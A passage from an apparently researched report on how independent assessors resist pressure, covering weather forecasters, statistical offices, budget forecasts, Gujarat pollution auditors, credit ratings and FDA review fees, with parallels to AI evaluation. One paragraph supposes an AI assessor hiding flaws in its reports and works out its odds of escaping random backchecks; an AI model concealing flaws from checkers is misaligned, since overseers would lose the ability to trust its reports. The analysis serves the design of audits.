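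The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded by a group of governments, runs a public contest for AI forecasts of the weather several weeks ahead and publishes updated scores every week. After the winter round, it released all the forecasts so that outsiders could verify the results, according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026). A losing team can therefore recalculate the scores itself, which makes this a stronger check than ForecastWatch's rankings offer.

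### Cuts to the public service

A government can weaken a public forecaster by cutting its staff, without interfering in its forecasts. The Weather Service lost several hundred employees to dismissals and early retirement in the first half of 2025, and some of its offices launched fewer weather balloons. The OECD's *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports experts' warnings that reduced data collection could make AI forecasts less reliable.

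The cuts did not visibly harm hurricane forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the center predicted the positions of Atlantic storms better than its average for the previous five years, and it set several records in the eastern Pacific. But they found that its forecasts of position were more accurate when US coastal warnings or watches were in force. They believe this is because aircraft and other instruments collect more data at those times. If they are right, collecting less data will eventually make forecasts worse, though better models may hide the loss for a while. Commercial forecasts that use the same data would get worse too, so customers could not avoid the problem by switching to them.

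### The Hurricane Dorian statement

The clearest case of political pressure on the Weather Service came in 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States. On September 1, President Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Residents began to ask questions, and the service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". Investigators later found no evidence that the office knew about the president's tweet.

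Four days later, the acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked the commerce secretary for "a correction or an explanation or both". The Commerce Department oversees the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the Weather Service. On September 6, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the best available probabilities.

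NOAA's scientific integrity officer hired the National Academy of Public Administration, an outside body, to investigate. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted on the agency's behalf the academy's findings that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken the agency's code of ethics, partly by failing to consult the Birmingham forecasters. Volz also recorded that neither had wanted to issue a statement and that both had felt "significant external pressure". They had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, but they released the statement even though the final text did not include their edit.

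Jacobs disputed the finding, arguing in comments published by NOAA (2022) that the investigators had never shown the statement to be scientifically wrong. He has a point, because the storm had a small chance of affecting part of southeast Alabama, and the Birmingham office had in effect put that chance at zero. But he also told investigators that the office had communicated the risk in the right way. The White House had not asked for better calibration, and the correction came five days after the tweet, too late to help anyone prepare.

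The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) put more of the blame on the department, concluding that it had required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve the agency's interests and that the Birmingham forecasters had acted properly. It warned that the rebuke could make forecasters more hesitant to issue safety messages. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that the inspector general accused the department of obstructing publication of the full report, which the department denied.

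The pressure did not change any forecast. The Birmingham office's message stood for five days, the storm missed Alabama, and anyone could check the message against the storm's path. But public scoring did not protect the forecasters from being rebuked for being right. NOAA's integrity policy protected them only a little, because it covered the agency's own staff and not the officials in the Commerce Department and the White House who had applied the pressure. The investigators could not interview some of the people most heavily involved. Volz made ten recommendations about rules, training and procedures, including that the department adopt its own integrity policy, but none penalised anyone.

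## How statistical offices resist political pressure, and when they fail

Governments are more tempted to interfere with official statistics than with weather forecasts. A minister gains when inflation, unemployment or the deficit looks low, and citizens can't check these figures by direct observation, as they can a forecast. Many countries therefore have rules to protect their statisticians, but the rules have worked unevenly. Argentina published false inflation figures for years, Greece prosecuted the man who corrected its deficit figures, and an American president dismissed the head of an agency whose figures he disliked.

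Statistical offices mostly measure what has already happened. Finance ministries also forecast growth and deficits, and a biased forecast takes longer to expose than a false measurement.

### The main rules

The UN General Assembly endorsed the broadest rules, the *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, in 2014. Under these principles, agencies should publish "on an impartial basis" and choose their methods "according to strictly professional considerations". No court enforces them, so a government that ignores them risks little beyond its reputation.

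The American rules began as Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in 2014. It gave statistical agencies four duties: publish relevant and timely figures, be accurate, be objective, and protect the confidentiality of people who answer surveys. The National Academies' *Establishment of a Federal Statistical Agency* quotes the directive's requirement that government departments "enable, support, and facilitate" this work. Congress later made the four duties law, and OMB (2024) turned them into a detailed regulation for 16 agencies and units.

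The "trust regulation", as statisticians call it, took effect in December 2024, but departments have until December 10, 2026, to change any rules that conflict with it. Inspectors general begin checking compliance that same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025).

Britain relies on an act of Parliament to protect official statistics from political pressure. HM Treasury's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* (2007), the official notes to the act, describes a Statistics Board that works at arm's length from ministers and reports to Parliament. The board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and writes a code of practice for official figures. It has little power over other departments, because a department that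 breaks the code only loses the label "National Statistics" for the figures concerned.

### What each rule prevents

A minister with bad unemployment figures might want to hold them back until after an election. Fixing release dates in advance makes such a delay conspicuous. Under the trust regulation, an American agency must publish its calendar before the year begins and give a detailed explanation if it changes a date. A fixed calendar does not stop anyone from altering the figures themselves.

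Limits on early access stop ministers from preparing a flattering account of a figure before anyone else has seen it, and stop insiders from trading on it. The UK Statistics Authority explains that under the British act, ministers decide the rules on early access, and the authority has to treat those rules as part of its own code. According to The Conversation, by 2017 114 people could see a single set of labour market figures before publication.

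John Pullinger, who headed the ONS as National Statistician, first tried shortening the list of people who saw statistics early and the time they had them, but decided within months that this wasn't working. In *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (2017), he announced that early access would stop on July 1 because the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe later found in *Drift Begone!* that shortly before some British releases, the pound had tended to move in the direction the figures would then push it. This stopped after the change, so somebody had probably been trading on leaks. Other departments that publish their own statistics kept pre-release access.

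American rules forbid department staff to comment on figures before their release, but the president still receives the most important ones early. On June 1, 2018, about an hour before a strong employment report was released, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to that morning's figures, so traders could guess that they were good.

Publishing methods makes it harder to change a figure by quietly changing the calculation. Suppose bread makes up 10% of household spending and its price rises by 30%, while everything else rises by 5%. Inflation is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 5% = 7.5%. An office that drops bread from the index can report 5%, but if it has to publish the contents of the index, anybody can see that bread is missing. A duty to publish revisions prevents an office from hiding its mistakes. The trust regulation requires agencies to disclose known sources of error and any errors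 they find after publication.

Giving professional statisticians control of methods is meant to stop ministers from ordering changes. American departments must let their statistical agencies publish without getting approval of the content from anyone outside the agency. In Britain, if the board overrules the National Statistician on a purely technical question, it must publish a statement and put it before Parliament.

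Fixed terms are meant to stop a government from replacing a chief who refuses to cooperate, but they work only if the law also limits dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves four years "unless sooner removed", so a president willing to take the blame can end the term at any time. The trust regulation gives agencies control of their methods, but its rules on accuracy and objectivity don't protect their heads from dismissal.

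### Argentina's price index

At Argentina's statistical office, INDEC, professional statisticians lost control of the price index before official inflation diverged from other estimates. In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the official responsible for domestic trade, began pressing INDEC's staff to reveal which shops they visited to collect prices. This information was confidential, partly because a government that knows the shops can pressure their owners. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, refused. The government removed her early in 2007, and official inflation soon fell well below what shoppers and private economists were observing.

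The government gained money as well as votes, because much of its debt was linked to the price index. If it owed 1 billion pesos of this debt and prices rose by 20%, the debt should have grown by 200 million pesos. If the official figure was 8%, the debt grew by only 80 million.

Alberto Cavallo, an economist working in the United States, exposed the gap between official and actual inflation in Argentina. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he compares official inflation in five Latin American countries with prices he collected from the website of each country's largest supermarket between October 2007 and March 2011. His indexes came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, he found inflation of about 20% a year, against an official rate of about 8%. At those rates, prices rose by about 86% over the period, while the official index rose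 by 30%.

The results from the other four countries make the finding about Argentina persuasive. A supermarket's website leaves out rent, transport and much else that households pay for, so if the study had covered only Argentina, the mismatch might have meant only that the method was poor. But a poor method would probably have failed in some of the other countries too.

Argentina's official inflation figures remained inaccurate even after they were publicly exposed. In 2011 the government fined consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own estimates of inflation. Opposition members of Congress, whom the law protected, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina, the first time it had censured any country over inaccurate data. But INDEC, the national statistics office, did not introduce a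 credible new index until 2016, after voters had elected another government.

### Greece's deficit and the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Until 2010 the Greek statistical service that measured the government's deficit was part of the finance ministry. In the spring of 2009 Greece told the European Union to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. After an election in October, a new government changed this to 12.5%. It also revised the reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7%, so past measurements had been wrong as well as the forecast. In January 2010 the European Commission blamed both poor methods and political interference.

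Greece responded by creating an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and Andreas Georgiou left the IMF to run it. In November 2010 he put the deficit for 2009 at 15.4% of GDP, partly because EU rules required him to count loss-making state companies as part of the government. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had often published Greek figures with a formal reservation. It accepted Georgiou's figures without one throughout his five years in the job.

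Some Greek politicians and former members of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify spending cuts. Prosecutors charged him in 2013. Courts repeatedly cleared him of falsifying the figures, but in 2017 he received a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent them to Eurostat without a board vote. The European statisticians' code of practice makes the head of an office solely responsible for such decisions. This is a sensible rule because a board with a vote on the deficit figure could choose to understate it.

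The law had protected Georgiou's figures, but it had not protected him, and by 2023 he had spent a decade defending himself. That year the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing, because its highest court had ignored his request to consult the EU's Court of Justice. The figures stood because Eurostat could check them and had no reason to prefer a particular result. A future head of the statistical office who remembers his case may still hesitate to report bad news.

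### The dismissal of the US labour statistics chief

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of jobs each month by surveying employers. Many reply late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate and revises it in each of the next two months. On August 1, 2025, it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the figures "rigged" and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

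The revision was large but not extraordinary. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it 28th among 482 releases since 1985. Trump also accused McEntarfer of overstating job growth in 2024 to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and cited later corrections of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. But the BLS had announced both corrections before the election, the larger in August 2024 and the smaller four days before the vote, which makes it unlikely that the agency was trying to help Harris.

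McEntarfer also had little opportunity to falsify the estimates. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing them and sees them only shortly before their release. She was in the second year of her four-year term.

McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for the year after her dismissal. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures. The BLS has announced job losses in several months since the dismissal. Hours before Matsumoto's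 confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Staff afraid of the president would have been tempted to soften these revisions.

The bureau has more trouble with money and staffing. Early in 2026, more than a third of its senior positions were thought to be vacant. Tight budgets made it collect fewer consumer prices and drop about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first time in its history that a month's rate was missing. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the plan will include statisticians. That would expose the people who compile the figures to the pressure that McEntarfer faced.

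Polls disagree on how much trust in federal statistics has fallen. SSRS (2026) surveyed 1,030 adults in March 2026 and reports that 47% tended to trust them, down from 53% in June 2025. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* uses a different panel and found that 51% did in September 2026, down from 55% in June 2025, a drop small enough to be chance.

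The averages may also hide opposite movements in the two parties. Fortune (2026) describes a poll in which Democrats' distrust of government information fell under President Biden and jumped when Trump returned, while Republicans' distrust rose and then fell. In the latest round, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had low trust in official information about crime. Many people seem to judge the figures by who is in power, which even a perfectly run office can't prevent.

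Bloom and colleagues, who include Groshen, tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. They used an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty about economic policy, which rose by 50% in the following week. Other news contributed, including the revisions and a resignation at the Federal Reserve. After adjusting for the revisions, they attributed to the dismissal only the share of articles about uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, 47 of 253. This left a 9% rise, which they translated into about $20 billion of lost output. The last step is rough because it converts a week of newspaper coverage into lost production, but even a tenth of that sum would be nearly three times the bureau's yearly budget of $704 million.

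### Optimism in official budget forecasts

A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can promise new spending without announcing a deficit. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compares official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for years further ahead.

| Years ahead | Growth overstated by (percentage points) | Budget balance overstated by (% of GDP) |
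|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, an error of 1.5% of GDP is £45 billion. Frankel's data ended around the 2008 financial crisis, which would have made even honest forecasts look optimistic. But the pattern among euro countries is hard to blame on the crisis. EU rules limit their deficits to 3% of GDP, and Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that governments above the limit were especially likely to forecast rapid improvements that never came. The rule gave them a reason to make their forecasts too optimistic, because promising a deficit below 3% was easier than achieving one.

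Chile gave independent experts, instead of ministers, the job of estimating two of the numbers that ministers are most tempted to inflate. The government bases its spending on the revenue it would collect if the economy were on trend and copper, the country's main export, sold at its long-run price. The experts estimate both the trend and the price. For copper, each expert submits a price, and the government drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest. If seven experts submit $2.00, $2.20, $2.30, $2.40, $2.50, $2.60 and $4.00 a pound, the plain average is $2.57, but the average without the two extremes is $2.40. One expert who is reckless or wants to please the government therefore has little effect. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average.

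However, the panels cover only part of the budget. Chile's finance ministry still forecasts tax revenue, and in 2024 its forecast was too high and it missed its target for the underlying deficit by more than 1% of GDP.

### Whether fiscal councils help

Many countries have set up fiscal councils, public bodies that check the government's budget forecasts or make their own. Frankel and Schreger found that forecasts were less optimistic in euro countries where an independent body provided them. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, in *Independent fiscal councils* (2019), also found that councils were associated with more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Neither result proves that councils improve forecasts, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council.

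Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), took over the official forecasts from the Treasury in 2010. Its recent record is mixed. In November 2022 it expected the economy to shrink by 1.4% in 2023, but the economy grew slightly. In March 2024 it expected the government to borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but actual borrowing was about £150 billion. Part of that gap came from a new government's decisions, which no forecaster could have known about.

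Another part came from the Treasury. The OBR later established that officials there knew of about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets but did not tell the OBR when it was preparing the March forecast. An independent forecaster still depends on the ministry for facts, much as METR depended on OpenAI for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

The OBR has also been persistently too optimistic about productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. It spent much of its first fifteen years forecasting a recovery that did not happen, and in November 2025 it cut its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. The OBR gained nothing from this optimism. Independence removes a motive for bias, but it does not prevent honest mistakes, and the OBR seems to have believed, like many economists, that growth would return to something like its old rate.

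### Private economic forecasters

Private forecasters have no budget to defend, but many want attention. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows how this can make their forecasts differ even if they all believe the same thing.

Suppose ten forecasters agree that growth next year has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. Newspapers praise whoever forecasts growth exactly, and the winners share the publicity equally. If all ten forecast 2%, each can expect 0.40 ÷ 10 = 4% of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to 3% can expect 20%, because nobody else has forecast 3%. Forecasters will keep switching until four say 2%, two say 1%, two say 3%, one says 0% and one says 4%. Each can then expect 10%, and nobody gains by switching.

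Six of the ten forecasters now publish numbers they don't consider the most likely. The average of the ten forecasts is still 2%, so this doesn't harm a reader who has all of them, but it may badly mislead a reader who has only one.

Laster and colleagues tested the theory on twenty years of American growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters kept departing far from it. Those with the most to gain from publicity, such as independent consultants, departed furthest. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because overconfident people are more likely to become independent consultants.

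Other forecasters stay close to the consensus, because being wrong hurts their reputations less when others are wrong too. Lamont (2002) found that as economists grew older and better established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate. Younger economists apparently avoided standing out because they still had reputations to make. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) found that forecasters revised their numbers towards the previous month's average, and that the group often converged on a value that turned out to be wrong. Herding is worse for readers than the pursuit of publicity, because averaging the forecasts doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

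### Whether distance from the minister explains the difference

Some official figures were reported honestly and others were not. How far the person producing a figure was from the minister who gained from it is a better explanation than public ownership, since all the statistical offices and budget forecasters in these cases were public. Greece is the clearest test because the same state measured the same deficit before and after 2010, and the figures became reliable once the finance ministry lost control of them. In Argentina, the government gained more control over the figures in 2007, and they became less reliable.

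Distance from the minister has to be measured from the people who compile a figure, because the head of the office may be much closer to politics than they are. A president could dismiss the head of the BLS at will, yet its figures apparently remained honest, because the commissioner did not produce them. To change them, Trump would have needed the cooperation of career staff several levels further down, who follow published methods and a fixed calendar.

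Venezuela's official inflation rate matched the one Cavallo calculated from supermarket prices from 2007 to 2011, although few people would have called the country's institutions independent. A government may leave its statisticians alone for years because it doesn't mind the figures, or because lying isn't worth the trouble. The statisticians' independence matters when the government has a reason to want different figures.

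ELSTAT gained its independence just as Eurostat began examining Greek figures much more closely, so it is impossible to say how much independence and outside checks each contributed. Argentina's experience suggests that outside checks alone are not enough, since INDEC continued to publish false figures for years after Cavallo and others had exposed them.

Protection from ministers does not guarantee that an office is competent or that people will answer its surveys. The ONS is well protected, but by 2023 only about 17% of the households it approached for its main labour market survey were taking part, and it had to suspend some of the results. An independent review in 2025 by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, put much of the blame for the office's troubles on its own management. Response rates to US household surveys also fell, by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year between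 2013 and 2023, according to the American Statistical Association.

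## Whether assessors favour whoever pays them

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. False reports that a plant was within its pollution limits fell by about 80%. Because all three changes were made at once, the experiment does not show how much each one mattered. Evidence from credit rating agencies, the US drug regulator and Boeing answers part of that question.

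### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and the chimney, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The court's rules already included safeguards like those that reformers propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But hardly anyone checked the reports, so plants could shop for a cheap and lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors had evidently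 skipped some measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

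Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, which those plants' auditors did not expect. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Plants | According to auditors | According to backchecks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
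| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. They usually placed the false readings just below the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to question them. For soot and dust from chimneys, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit, while the auditors reported 7%.

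Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules, so the new rules did not work by attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than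 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The auditors became more honest while remaining private firms, but this required a public regulator with the power to make plants accept auditors they had not chosen. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might in time collude with the people who backcheck them. Under either set of rules, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. Pollution is also easier to check than the danger of an AI model, because two people with the same instrument can measure the same chimney.

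### Why checking one reading in five deters

Checking only a fifth of an auditor's work sounds lax, but an auditor that cheats routinely will soon be caught. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, a single false reading escapes 80% of the time. The chance that ten false readings all escape is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. In practice the colleges measured several pollutants on one visit, so ten false readings from one visit would stand or fall together. The calculation fits an auditor that cheats on ten separate visits.

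A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so one mismatch between an audit and a backcheck does not prove that the auditor lied. The researchers therefore averaged the differences over nine measurements of water and air, so that accidental errors would largely cancel out and leave the auditor's bias.

Repeating 20% of assessments would deter AI assessors less, because they make far fewer assessments. An assessor that hid a flaw in each of three reports would have about a 51% chance of avoiding detection in all three. To reduce that chance to 11%, somebody would have to repeat about half of its assessments.

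### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, but they found two signs that checking had an effect of its own.

One piece of evidence comes from the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling for a year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, where it stayed flat. Random assignment and central payment had been in place since the first year, so they can't explain the jump, though something else might have changed at the same time.

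The other sign comes from the surprise measurements, or backchecks, at plants under the old rules, which still chose and paid their auditors. Auditors who had recently had one of these plants backchecked began to report more accurately at other such plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that auditors who expect a check become more careful even when the client pays them.

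Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Checking alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, since leniency won them clients under the old rules, and random assignment removed that reason. The changes may therefore have had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, in which case the 80% cannot be divided exactly among them.

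### Credit ratings and the borrowers who pay for them

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Because of this four-year gap, researchers can compare ratings when little changed except who paid for them.

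*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is where a conflict of interest would be strongest.

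The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. So payment alone produced a bias, but a much milder one than in Gujarat. The higher ratings may have been at least as accurate, because a borrower that pays may share more private information with the agency. Other research on the same switch found that ratings paid for by borrowers became better predictors of default than those paid for by investors.

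More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. An honest agency would ignore how much a downgrade would cost the borrower. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility that Disney arranged in 2005, a fall from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further fall to A− would have added as much as $225,000 a year in interest.

In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 such loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. The chance of a downgrade averaged 2.6% per quarter. It was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Over a four-year loan, that would cut the chance of at least one downgrade from about 34% to 26%.

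Companies that expect to do well might accept loans with steep penalties because they don't expect to pay them. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared the same loan at different times, after its terms were fixed, and found an even larger effect. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. It also didn't seem to come from companies hiding bad news. When commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, everybody could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble, yet the agencies mostly downgraded those that a downgrade would cost little.

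In February 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle US government claims that it had inflated ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and it recommitted to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias in ratings of company loans weakened afterwards. Their data end less than two years later, before Moody's reached its own settlement, so the bias may have weakened later. But if such a large penalty over mortgage ratings did not quickly change how agencies rated company loans, the threat of punishment after a disaster is a poor substitute for routine checks.

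### Ratings paid for by investors

Some credit rating agencies charge investors instead of borrowers, who may want flattering ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared one such agency, Egan-Jones, with three paid by borrowers, and found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Of the borrower-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

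Investors may also want a particular rating. An American insurer has to hold $1.30 of its own capital for every $100 of bonds rated BBB, and $4.60 for every $100 rated BB. It would therefore like risky bonds, which pay more interest, to be rated as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to give better ratings to bonds with higher yields, after allowing for many other features of the bonds and their issuers. Moody's did not. This is the pattern Egan-Jones's clients would have wanted, but the agency may simply have disagreed with the market about which bonds were risky. Only later defaults could show whether it was right.

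*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants playing an investor-paid agency leaned towards ratings that suited their clients' investments. This bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating. Although this is a laboratory result, it is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat that the prospect of a check restrains bias even when the payer has an interest in the answer. It also gives reason to doubt that insurers would be neutral buyers of AI assessments, since an insurer that has already sold a policy may prefer not to hear that the risk is higher than it thought.

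Removing the motive for bias also does not make assessors more skilled. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examines S&P's ratings of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) after the market for those bonds collapsed. Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P could no longer win new fees by giving generous ratings. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS listed 257 bonds that they expected to lose their entire value, as all of them eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of these bonds as fairly safe.

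Lucas concludes that years of easy fees had left S&P's analysts bad at judging credit. But S&P may instead have been reluctant to downgrade because doing so meant admitting that its earlier ratings were wrong, and because it was still earning fees from other borrowers. Lucas also judges S&P against his own reports for UBS. Even so, an AI assessor that had produced lenient reports for years might not become rigorous as soon as its funding changed.

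### Drug companies' fees and the speed of reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest parallel to a public AI institute funded by the industry it assesses. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it fees to review their products. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States cannot choose a more lenient regulator, so the FDA does not risk losing clients by being strict.

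In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline of six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. No law forces it to meet these deadlines, but its authority to collect the fees expires every few years, and Congress considers how often it met them when deciding whether to renew that authority. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got new treatments sooner, and the money helped pay for more reviewers.

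Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in 2008 whether the deadlines also made reviews worse. They studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the two months before their deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. The 97 included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

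The FDA disputed the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA staff could not reproduce them, and that a senior official pointed out that the agency approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's own data showed somewhat more withdrawals among last-minute approvals, but too few to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency could always reject a drug if it had doubts.

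The dispute was hard to settle because the numbers were small. The 14% represents only about 14 drugs and the 3% about six. If the FDA's dates had moved five of the 14 drugs into the other group, the rates would have been about 10% and 5%, a difference that could be due to chance. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter's team rechecked the data and still found the link.

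A later study of more drugs, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), strengthens the case. It showed that the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Once the six-month deadline existed, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before 1992. Among 337 drugs, last-minute approvals had about seven times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and about three times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind.

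The link between approval just before the deadline and later withdrawal is probably real, though withdrawals are so rare that its exact size is uncertain. Difficult cases take longer, so drugs that take until the deadline might be more dangerous to begin with. But the comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, which presumably included many of the most difficult cases. Carpenter and colleagues also allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

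This bias differs from that of the Gujarat auditors. The fees rewarded prompt decisions rather than directly rewarding favourable ones, because the FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. The industry did not need to influence any individual decision, because it had helped to negotiate how much time reviewers would get for all of them. Fees and deadlines were both introduced in 1992, so nobody can say what effect fees would have had without deadlines.

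### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

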